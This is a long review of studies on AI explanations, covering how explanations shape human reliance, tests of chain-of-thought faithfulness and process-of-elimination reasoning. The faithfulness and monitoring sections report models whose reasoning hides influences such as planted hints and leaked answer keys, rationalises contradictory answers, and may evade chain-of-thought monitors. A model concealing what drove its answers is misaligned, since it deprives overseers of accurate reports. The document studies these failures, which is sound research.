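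The gap in trust between correct and wrong answers varied with the question's difficulty and subject. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for correct ones. On hard questions, readers trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98), where a reader can test the steps. Being able to test the steps can't fully explain the difference, since trust in wrong answers was also much lower in politics and history, where people may have known more.

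Explanations can help a great deal when readers have all the information they need to check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which supplies the premises with each question. People got 72.5% right with a model's explanation, compared with 48.5% when they saw only its answer. They also recovered more often from the model's mistakes, though still less than half the time. Results were less favourable in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), where persuasive explanations made people rely more on the model's predictions and take longer to decide, without meaningfully improving average accuracy.

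### Choosing when to show a reason for doubt

If one-sided explanations make people accept more advice, they may help people who accept too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering two-option science questions and with doctors choosing among four diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw an assistant's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

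Trust affected how people treated the next piece of advice. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at higher trust.

In these experiments, the researchers simulated the assistant and controlled its errors. They used GPT-4o to write the explanations. In one prompt, they asked for a "convincing" case that a given option was correct, "even if you don't believe" it was. This produced a supporting rationale for an assigned side, like those that Li and colleagues collected. In the other prompt, they asked for a counter-explanation, in which GPT-4o was to say that the option was probably correct but give one or two reasons why it might not be. For a child with suspected laryngitis, GPT-4o kept the diagnosis but noted that pain in the tonsil could point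 to tonsillitis or pharyngitis. A counter-explanation is a mild refuting rationale for the assistant's own answer and doesn't include a full case for another option.

People saw the supporting explanation only when their trust was below 5, and the counter-explanation only when it was above 8. The ranges below cover two versions of the science task and the diagnosis task. They include only problems on which trust was that low or that high and the person had first disagreed with the assistant.

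| Text shown | Main error | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation, at low trust | Under-reliance fell 13–31% | Fell 9–38% | Rose 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation, at high trust | Over-reliance fell 10–23% | Fell 19–36% | Rose 8–20% |

Total inappropriate reliance is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate. Both rates count equally even if the assistant is rarely wrong, so accuracy is a better measure of whether people benefited.

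Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, and constant counter-explanations lost much of their effect, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. Some of the explanations' benefit may have come from slowing people down. In a separate test, a ten-second pause with no added text reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

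The final experiment replaced the simulation with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, which answered each science question ten times with a chain of thought. The most frequent answer became the advice. When trust was low, people also saw one of the chains that led to it. When trust was high, they saw a chain that led to the other answer, if any of the ten did. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Of the experiments, this one came closest to showing people a case for a rival option, but there was no opposing argument to show when all ten chains made the same mistake.

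An ordinary assistant would have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do this from the record of earlier answers but could not reliably identify when trust was low or high. Their participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, whereas doctors at work often do not.

### Evidence for and against every option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that machines should stop giving recommendations for some decisions. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what he thinks you should do, even when he isn't confident, and then justifies it. Prudence asks which decision you are considering, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Most systems that explain their recommendations resemble Bluster. Miller argues that a recommendation makes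 people fixate on one option, and that improving the explanations attached to it doesn't help people who ignore them.

His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. The doctor selects a diagnosis and sees which features of the lesion support it and which count against it. The doctor controls the order of the inquiry and makes the decision.

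Evidence against each option is important. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on a first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. The case for one answer to a true/false claim is also the case against the other, but with seven diagnoses, a supporting rationale for each would leave out much of the evidence those trainees looked for.

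Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal on 302 laypeople, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from a statistical model, which measured how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against a price band. For a feature $x$ and a price band $h$, the weight of evidence is

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar h)},$$

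where $\bar h$ stands for the other two bands. If a feature is three times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, its weight for "high" is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If it is a third as common, the weight is about −1.1.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
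| The same evidence, without the recommendation | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| The evidence for all three price bands | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the recommendation reduced over-reliance in both cases, but people needed the evidence about the other bands to use the remaining information well. Those who saw all the evidence also gave somewhat better probabilities for the three bands than either of the other groups.

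The test favoured the proposal in one respect, because Le and colleagues chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. Compared with the recommendation, the full evidence reduced over-reliance by 20.6 points and raised under-reliance by 6.6. Even if every avoided mistake became a correct answer, the change would lose more correct answers than it gained once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. Miller himself recommends the approach for infrequent, important decisions, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers.

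### The cost in time and the danger of equal fluency

Evidence about every option gives people more to think about, and Miller doubts that it could ever reduce mental effort. Participants in the house-price task took no longer with it, averaging about 18 minutes in each group, but they looked at short displays of six features. Prose takes longer to read, and a case for and against each of seven diagnoses would require 14 texts, or six if the tool first narrowed the list to three. Miller concedes that people may also ignore the evidence, as many ignore explanations now, but hopes that control over the inquiry will keep them engaged.

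A more serious difficulty is that written arguments, unlike measured evidence, may not show how weak an option is. In the house-price task, a weak option looked weak because the weights against it were large and negative. When two price bands had similar evidence, people could see that the model was unsure, and some fell back on what they knew about houses. A language model can argue as fluently for a weak option as for a strong one, so two equally fluent arguments don't necessarily mean that the question is close. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read both explanations were right on only 56% of the claims that the model had misjudged, not far above guessing.

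Measured evidence can also mislead, so showing all the options helps only if there is evidence for the correct one. For one house that had sold for a high price, the weights all favoured "medium" and strongly opposed "high", and every participant chose "medium".

Written arguments are more useful when readers can check them against something other than each other, as judges of debates can with verified quotations. A Wikipedia passage would have settled Joe Torre's rank. Si and colleagues did not test the passages together with explanations for both answers, but they did test them with a single explanation. On claims where that explanation was wrong, people given both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people given the passages alone. The readers given both spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they had apparently read the passages, and the explanation still misled some of them. The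 passages may help even less outside a paid experiment because, as Sun notes, few people inspect the sources an assistant offers.

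## A model explains its own choice: tests of faithfulness

In a claim-checking experiment, Si and colleagues found that people who read a single explanation tend to follow it even when it is wrong. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether the explanation was also the model's real reason. To test this, researchers change something, such as the question or the explanation, and observe whether the answer and the stated reason change together.

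### Causing the answer and describing the cause

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its decision. Only text that comes before the answer can be causally faithful, but a post-hoc explanation can still be explanatorily faithful.

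*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a causal test. The experimenter cuts a chain of thought short after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and has the model answer from each fragment. Suppose a model writes six sentences about bread and mould before choosing the bread box. If it chooses the bread box from the first sentence alone and from every longer fragment, the other five sentences probably made no difference. The test can show that an answer did not need the text, but not what the answer depended on.

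### Planted hints

One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to add a possible influence to the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features, such as an answer attributed to an expert, which swayed models whose chains of thought never mentioned them.

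Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six kinds of hint into exam questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. By Young's account, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

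Young repeated the test with 12 reasoning models, nearly all publicly downloadable, and 498 four-option questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted a hint as influencing the answer if the answer changed to that option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought presented its conclusion as depending on the hint. The table covers the five hints that consisted of text, each tried 5,976 times.

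| What the hint claimed | Answers that moved to the hinted option | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
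| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged 69.7% of these influences overall. They most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, and least often those that appealed to authority or to the models' own consistency.

The lowest figure may be too low, because an answer can also change by chance, and then there is no influence to acknowledge in the chain of thought. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed 186 answers. If chance alone changed about that many under the first hint in the table, the models acknowledged that hint in about half of the cases where it did change the answer.

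A larger uncertainty is what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young also classified the chains with a keyword search and used a panel of three models for the cases it missed. This method gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% in the table. A chain can mention the professor but then present the same answer as independently reached, which the keyword search counts as an acknowledgement but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the hint may not.

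Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A rate from this test therefore describes a particular model, hint and judge, not the honesty of reasoning models in general.

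Users often see only the final reply. When a hint influenced the answer, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the replies did, by a keyword count. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that replies are short and leave out most of the reasoning, especially when the prompt asks for exactly one answer.

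When a model follows a hint to a wrong option without acknowledging the hint, its chain of thought is in effect a supporting rationale for that option. This is similar to the methods that assign a model a side to argue, except that the reader doesn't know the side came from the prompt. The test only covers influences that the experimenter planted. A model could acknowledge all of them and still have a habit it never mentions, such as preferring the second option.

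### Reversed questions

Reversing a question can reveal a bias that no one deliberately introduced. If X and Y differ in size, a model that gives the same answer to "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" must be wrong on one of them. Maieutic prompting uses a similar check to discard unstable explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) examined how models justify both answers, using 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions on topics such as places and film release dates.

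In one pair of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. With the names reversed, the same reasoning leads to yes, but the model answered no again, writing that one place cannot meaningfully be south of another on a different continent. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but the two are inconsistent. The model answered no in 198 of 200 runs for the first question and in 126 of 200 for the second.

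Because a single contradiction could be an accident, Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or towards no overall.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

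The share of pairs flagged was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two flagged pairs (0.04%) when it could reason at moderate length before answering. With a much higher limit on reasoning length, it had slightly more, because it invented grounds for an answer instead of declining questions for lack of information.

Some flagged pairs may not show unfaithful reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous questions but estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, which matters for models with only 1% or 2% of pairs flagged. The reversed wording could also lead a model to recall different facts, and a model that reasons faithfully from different facts can contradict itself. For the typical model, about half of the flagged pairs involved only changed facts, such as two release dates for one film. In another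 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, so differences in recall cannot explain those pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found traces of the lean in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. They call their evidence for rationalisation preliminary, which seems right. The pairs are good evidence that something unmentioned affects the verdict, but weaker evidence that the model reaches the verdict first and then produces reasons for it.

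The reversal test works only if the model gets one of the two questions wrong. To study correct answers, Arcuschin and colleagues used university-level competition mathematics. One problem is to find every positive whole number $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had excluded every $n$ from 2 upwards, though its text contains no such examination, and gave the correct answer, 1. When asked in a separate session, the model labelled the step invalid.

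### Edits to the question

A smaller change is to insert one word into the question. If this changes the answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions from three datasets, including the sentence pairs of e-SNLI.

In one pair of sentences, a teacher warns her pupils about their behaviour in a museum, and the second sentence claims that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Qwen2.5-72B called the pair neutral. When "enjoy" was changed to "exultantly enjoy", it switched to contradiction, and its explanation mentioned the exultant enjoyment. In another pair, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the second sentence says he is outdoors. Qwen gave neutral a probability of 99.8%. When the building was described as "greyish", it gave entailment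 a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't explain the switch, because the man was sweeping the ground in both versions.

Earlier work scored models by how many of the answer-changing words their explanations mentioned. An explanation that copies out the whole question gets a perfect score on that measure. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure whether explanations mention words that changed the answer more often than words that did not. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of words that changed the answer and appear in the explanation, $n_{10}$ those that changed it but do not appear, $n_{01}$ those that appear but changed nothing, and $n_{00}$ the rest. The correlation is

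$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer. The explanations mention 30 of those 50 (60%) and 190 of the other 950 (20%), so $\phi$ is 0.21. If 500 of the words had changed the answer and the explanations had mentioned the same percentage of each group, $\phi$ would have been 0.41, nearly double, although the model explains itself in the same way. This is a problem in practice because inserted words seldom change an answer. On one of the datasets, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen's answer.

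To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues asked for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, and took the area under the curve. This area is the AUROC, a measure also used to evaluate confidence scores. A value of 0.5 means that the mentions don't indicate which words mattered. With a single length, the area is one plus the difference between the two shares, all divided by two, so the invented model scores $(1 + 0.6 - 0.2)/2 = 0.7$ in both cases.

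The experiments covered 75 models from 13 families, and the open models ranged from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. By this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family, and every measure rose with accuracy on the original questions. Young found almost no relation between size and acknowledging hints, but he compared models from different families, which differ in training as well as size. His two models from the American institute AI2 fit the pattern within families. The one with 7 billion parameters acknowledged hints 56.9% of the time, and the one with 32 billion did so 81.0% of the time.

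Siegel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the trend. On common-sense questions, the best way to find the answer may also be the way a person would explain it. A model that has learned to write human-sounding explanations would then score well even if those explanations revealed nothing about the model itself. The scoring also checks only whether the word appears, so an explanation that calls the word irrelevant counts as mentioning it, and one that uses a synonym does not.

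### Rewriting the explanation

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used a test that edits the explanation and leaves the question unchanged.

1. The model receives the question with its own explanation as a paragraph to consult, and answers.
2. The model edits the paragraph, changing as little as possible, so that it supports another option.
3. In a new session, the model answers the question with the edited paragraph. If it now chooses the other option, the original explanation counts as faithful. If not, it counts as unfaithful.

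In the bread question, the model might explain that cold makes bread go stale. The edited explanation might be that cold keeps bread from going mouldy. If the model now chooses the refrigerator, the original explanation passes the test.

A pass shows only that the model's answer can follow a text of this kind when the text is in the prompt. The original explanation may have had nothing to do with the original answer. Since the prompt includes an instruction to consider the paragraph, a model that follows instructions will tend to pass whatever its earlier reasons were. For example, a model that chose the bread box only because that option came second could still choose the refrigerator after reading a paragraph in favour of refrigerators, and its invented reason about staling would count as faithful. A failure does not prove that the explanation was unfaithful either. A model that did choose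 the bread box because of staling may rely on its own knowledge of staling instead of the edited paragraph and keep its answer.

Dhaini and colleagues accept that such tests do not reveal the hidden process behind an answer, and that the rewriting test depends on the model's ability to write a valid edit. Their second measure is a score that combines three equally weighted parts. The first is another version of the rewriting test, in which the prompt asks for the option that best answers the question "based on the explanation". The second checks whether the explanation can answer questions that the model derived from it. The third blanks out the words the model identifies as most important and checks whether the model then reports that it has too little information. An explanation counted as faithful if its score was at or above the 75th percentile for its dataset.

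The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations, as often as two unrelated tests would if either one passed half of them. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, nearly half of the explanations passed the combined score and failed the rewriting test, while very few did the reverse. On questions about what caused an event, it was more common for explanations to fail the combined score and pass the rewriting test.

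With the small model Mistral 7B, at least 63% of the GSM8K explanations counted as faithful on the combined score, although the threshold was meant to pick out only the top quarter. Many explanations must have tied at the cut-off.

Dhaini and colleagues tested which explanations are useful in a prompt. They gave four models (GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama and Mistral 7B) six worked examples before each new question, with explanations written by people, by another model or by the model itself. The questions came from GSM8K and five other datasets, which covered common sense, natural language inference, sarcasm, logical expressions and causes. The table shows average accuracy when the examples included the model's own explanations and when they included none.

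| Worked examples in the prompt | Five other sets | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no explanations | 67.9% | 72.4% |
| Random | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| Most faithful by the combined score | 70.6% | 76.3% |
| Most faithful by the rewriting test | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| Least faithful by the combined score | 67.7% | 64.2% |
| Least faithful by the rewriting test | 73.7% | 30.7% |

On average across the six sets, choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about one point over a random choice, and choosing the least faithful lowered it by about four. Outside mathematics, however, the explanations that did worst on the rewriting test gave the best results.

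Choosing explanations also determines which questions appear in the prompt. Using the questions selected for faithfulness without their explanations raised accuracy on the five sets from 67.9% to about 70%, so part of any gain from faithful explanations may come from better example questions.

The content of an explanation did matter. When Dhaini and colleagues attached the models' own explanations to the wrong questions, accuracy was 3.8 points lower on average than with the explanations rated most faithful by the combined score. Explanations by people or by another model usually worked better than the models' own, although these don't describe how the answering model reaches its answers. In a worked example, an explanation's relevance to the question seems to matter more than its faithfulness.

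### What an argument for a rejected option adds

Each of these tests checks for a mismatch between a model's answer and its stated reason. By contrast, asking a model to argue for an option it rejected gives evidence about how much to conclude from an explanation that sounds good. The reasoning below is an inference that none of these experiments tested directly.

Let $C$ mean that the stated reason caused the choice, $\bar C$ that it did not, and $F$ that the explanation is fluent and convincing. By Bayes' rule,

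$$\frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(\bar C \mid F)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\bar C)} \times \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid \bar C)}.$$

The last fraction determines how far a convincing explanation should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader is initially 50% confident that the stated reason was real, and the model writes a convincing explanation 90% of the time when it was. If the model would do so only 30% of the time when the reason was not real, the fraction is 3 and the reader's confidence should rise to 75%. If it would do so 85% of the time, the reader's confidence should rise only to 51%.

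Nobody can tell from the model's explanation of its own choice whether the 30% or the 85% is closer to the truth. An argument for the rejected option helps, because the model didn't choose that option and so the argument's overall case cannot be the reason for a choice. If the model argues as well for the refrigerator as for the bread box, it can write a convincing case for an option without that case having led it to choose the option. The fluency of its explanation is then no evidence that the explanation describes the cause of its choice.

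Some examples already suggest that models can argue plausibly for different answers to the same question. Li and colleagues' model generated equally fluent arguments for the damp sponge and the dry one, and Gemini produced reasonable arguments for both of its answers about the river.

A correct option usually has more true facts in its favour, so a better argument for the chosen option may reflect those facts rather than the model's reasons. The fairest comparison is therefore with a rejected option that is nearly as plausible. Two equally good arguments don't prove that the explanation is unfaithful either, because the model may have weighed the considerations in both and narrowly preferred one option.

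Planted hints could be used to test whether fluency is a sign of faithfulness. An experimenter could take questions where a hint is known to have changed the model's answer, remove the hint, and have the model argue for the old and new answers in separate sessions. Readers would then rate these arguments and the model's original explanations without knowing which was which. If they rated explanations that concealed the hint as highly as those that acknowledged it, and the requested arguments as highly as both, fluency would be useless as a sign of faithfulness, at least for those questions.

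### The case for post-hoc explanations

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that a post-hoc explanation, one that did not cause the answer, can still be faithful, and that an explanation that is not post-hoc can be unfaithful. An experiment in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports this distinction. When a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, which suggests that the chain was superfluous, it usually had a strong belief about the question. Unfaithful chains occurred more often where its belief was weak, so the superfluous chains were often not the unfaithful ones.

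A post-hoc explanation can be useful even when it is certainly not the model's reason for its answer. Dhaini and colleagues chose worked examples from questions the model had answered wrongly and had it write a new explanation for the correct option, which it had rejected. On the five datasets other than GSM8K, average accuracy was 4.7 points higher with these explanations than with the model's explanations of its own wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the logical expressions, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points on the common-sense questions.

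A true remark about how bread goes stale is useful to someone storing a loaf, whatever led the model to make it. Faithfulness matters when the reader wants to know about the model, for instance whether it has been using an answer key.

### Written reasoning as a way to monitor models

That second use has become more important. In the 2026 version of their paper, Arcuschin and colleagues write that people increasingly rely on chains of thought to check whether models reason correctly and safely. Three of them work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. The paper gives no figure for how much any developer depends on the practice. Arcuschin and colleagues consider written reasoning a promising way to monitor models and report that most of it is faithful. However, they recommend using it to find reasons to reject an output, not to certify that the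 output is correct.

A chain of thought that openly relies on a stolen answer key is a good reason to discard the answer, but the absence of such an admission is a much weaker reason to accept one. Across the five text hints in Young's counts, 3,115 answers moved to the planted wrong option without an acknowledgement that the judge recognised. In 19,604 other runs, the hint had no such effect. Even if all of those runs looked clean because none mentioned a hint, about 14% of the clean-looking chains would still have hidden an influence. The share in ordinary use could be far lower, since most prompts contain no planted answer.

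It could also be higher where monitoring matters most. Siegel and colleagues point out that monitoring is meant to catch reasoning that people would not approve of, such as deception, but their own tests use everyday questions that don't call for such reasoning. They suggest testing models on tasks where the only way to get full marks is to use information that the instructions forbid.

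## Process of elimination: reasoning about why an option is wrong

In process of elimination, a model has to find a wrong option and explain what is wrong with it, instead of explaining why its chosen option is right. People do this in exams, and Balepur and colleagues point to other tasks that depend on it, such as diagnosing an illness or a machine fault by ruling out possible causes. In their experiments, language models from 2023 were worse at this than at picking the right option, often by a wide margin.

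### True arguments and misleading ones

Valid reasoning from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, so an argument that a wrong option is right must have a flaw. It may contain a falsehood, as when NILE generated the claim that a propeller is a type of ball, or an inference that does not follow. It may also leave out something decisive. For example, the case for refrigerating bread mentions mould but omits staling. An argument that the refrigerator is the wrong place for bread has a true conclusion, so every step in it can be true.

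The reverse is true of the right option, the bread box. A case for it can be wholly true, while a case against it must mislead. An argument can be honest only if its conclusion is true, whether it supports an option or refutes one.

If exactly one of $n$ options is right, one sound argument for it is enough to answer the question, but reaching the answer by elimination takes $n-1$ sound refutations. If five options start out equally likely, refuting one raises the probability of each of the others only from 20% to 25%.

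Errors also build up over repeated eliminations. A model that keeps the right option 95% of the time at each step has only a $0.95^4 = 81\%$ chance of still having it after four eliminations. Elimination also requires a complete list of options. An exam provides one, but a doctor who has ruled out six of seven diagnoses has not established the seventh if the patient might have an illness that isn't on the list.

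### Do maieutic prompting and debate only support options?

Balepur and colleagues describe maieutic prompting and debate as methods that produce supporting rationales for several options, and say they were the first to examine specifically whether models can reason about why an option is incorrect. This overstates the contrast with maieutic prompting, because an argument for "false" is also an argument against the statement. In their example, the statement is that 1 is greater than 2, and the text after "False, because" would explain why that is wrong. The model then argues against its own explanations as well.

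The paper leaves yes/no questions out of its tests because arguing for one answer is the same as arguing against the other. It thereby comes close to conceding that the two kinds of argument are not clearly distinct. The distinction also fails for debate, since debaters defend their own answer and attack the rival one.

Process of elimination still differs in a narrower way from maieutic prompting and debate, which assign sides and so require someone to argue for a false conclusion. In process of elimination, the model chooses which option to reject, so it never has to write anything that contradicts its own judgment. An argument for the right option can also differ in content from an argument against a wrong one when the options are more than "true" and "false". For example, people put grapes in a shopping cart because groceries go there before checkout, and they don't put them in their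 mouths because they haven't paid yet. A model could be good at giving the first kind of reason and poor at giving the second.

### Picking and eliminating with two options

Balepur and colleagues compared how well models pick the right option and reject the wrong one, using 500 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, which cover everyday knowledge and social situations, and ARC and OpenBookQA, which cover science. They kept only one wrong option per question, so identifying the right option also identified the wrong one. Every prompt began with ten worked examples, and the correct response was A in half of them.

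The seven models were GPT-3.5 and three sizes each of LLaMA-2 and Falcon, two openly available families. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Picking, no reasoning | Eliminating, no reasoning | Picking, chain of thought | Eliminating, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.6 | 32.0 | 86.2 | 45.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 85.8 | 26.6 | 86.8 | 42.1 |
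| LLaMA-2 70B | 93.0 | 84.6 | 91.6 | 80.8 |
| Falcon 7B | 51.6 | 47.2 | 69.0 | 46.6 |
| Falcon 40B | 89.2 | 74.0 | 87.6 | 53.2 |
| Falcon 180B | 92.4 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.0 | 77.8 | 93.7 | 85.3 |

Eliminating scored lower than picking in all 56 comparisons across the four datasets, with and without reasoning. The difference was statistically significant in all but six.

Some of the scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing. When asked to pick the incorrect option without giving reasoning, LLaMA-2 13B did so only 26.6% of the time and picked the correct option the other 73.4%. Guessing could not produce errors this consistent, so the model must have known many of the answers and responded as if asked to pick the correct option.

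The largest models had much smaller gaps, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that only large models may be able to eliminate wrong options reliably. The trend is clear for LLaMA-2 but less so for Falcon, whose smallest model was already so poor at picking the right answer that its accuracy had little room to fall.

Writing out the reasoning helped less with eliminating the wrong option than with picking the right one. By a count of the published scores, it raised accuracy at picking in 20 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, but accuracy at eliminating in only 12. It never helped Falcon to eliminate. Without reasoning, Falcon 180B identified the wrong option on CommonsenseQA almost as often as the right one, but when it had to explain first, its accuracy at eliminating fell by 12.6 points. That model's difficulty was therefore in writing the refutation.

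The prompts may have made the task harder. Balepur and colleagues wrote each worked example to discuss only the option it named, to prevent unhelpful rationales such as "The answer is (A). So the incorrect answer is (B)." That is reasonable in a test of refutation, but it rules out the easiest method, which is to find the right answer and name the other option. GPT-3.5 picked the right option 93.7% of the time, so with this method it would have scored 93.7% at elimination instead of 85.3%. Someone who only wants to remove wrong options could let the model find the right answer first.

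A few of the worked examples also contain weak refutations. In one from Social IQa, Bailey has taken hostages for money, and the options are that Bailey will "be tried as a felon" or "serve a 10 year sentence". The rationale against the second option is that nobody knows how long the sentence will be. This shows that the option is uncertain, not that it is wrong. In commonsense questions, the wrong option is often just less good than the right one, so it is hard to explain what is wrong with it without comparing the two.

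### How eliminations go wrong

Balepur and colleagues read 50 rationales from CommonsenseQA and ARC in which the largest model of each family failed to eliminate the wrong option. They sorted the failures into six types. In each example below, the model rejected or tried to reject the option that the dataset counts as correct.

| Type of error | Question and options | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
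| Misaligned rationale | Which biomolecule has no carbon-nitrogen bond: nucleic acid or carbohydrate? | Carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, so "carbohydrate" is incorrect |
| Reasoning error | Which will retain the most energy from the Sun: sand or grass? | Sand conducts heat poorly, so it will not retain much energy |
| No breakdown into steps | Which object does a belt of asteroids orbit: Saturn or the Sun? | The Sun is not orbited by a belt of asteroids |
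| Hallucination | What is the charge of a hydrogen atom that gives up one electron: +1 or +2? | The incorrect answer is "neutral" |
| Question unsuited to elimination | How fast is a runner who covers 3,000 metres in 10 minutes: 5 or 100 metres per second? | The question does not give the number of seconds in 10 minutes |
| Faulty question | What does the body do during physical competition: release heat or sweat? | Sweat is a result of releasing heat, so "sweat" is incorrect |

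Most of the failures were reasoning errors or misaligned rationales. A misaligned rationale argues that an option is right, or fails to argue that it is wrong, and then labels it incorrect. In the carbohydrate example, the chemistry is sound and leads to the right answer, and only the final label is wrong. A reader who ignored that label would learn more from this rationale than from many of the successful ones.

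Balepur and colleagues also read 20 rationales from failed attempts to pick the right option. Most contained reasoning errors, and misaligned rationales were less prominent, which suggests that the models better understood what picking required.

The running question is a debatable example of a question unsuited to elimination. A speed of 100 metres per second is 360 kilometres per hour, and anyone can reject that for a runner without doing the division. A sum that Balepur and colleagues mention elsewhere is a better example. If the options for $2 + 2 \times 2$ are 4 and 6, it is very hard to explain why 4 is wrong without working out that the answer is 6. For such questions, refuting the wrong option requires solving the problem, so it cannot be easier than picking the right one.

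### Do the two strategies contradict each other?

On a two-option question, picking the right answer and eliminating the wrong one agree if the model eliminates the option it did not pick. For GPT-3.5 with chain of thought on CommonsenseQA, they agreed on 86.0% of questions, while two runs of picking agreed on 97.6%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that models have an innate logical inconsistency that random variation between runs cannot explain.

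The difference in accuracy explains much of this particular result. Let $p$ be the accuracy of picking, $e$ the accuracy of eliminating and $b$ the share of questions on which both are right. With two options, the strategies agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = b + (1 - p - e + b) = 1 - p - e + 2b.$$

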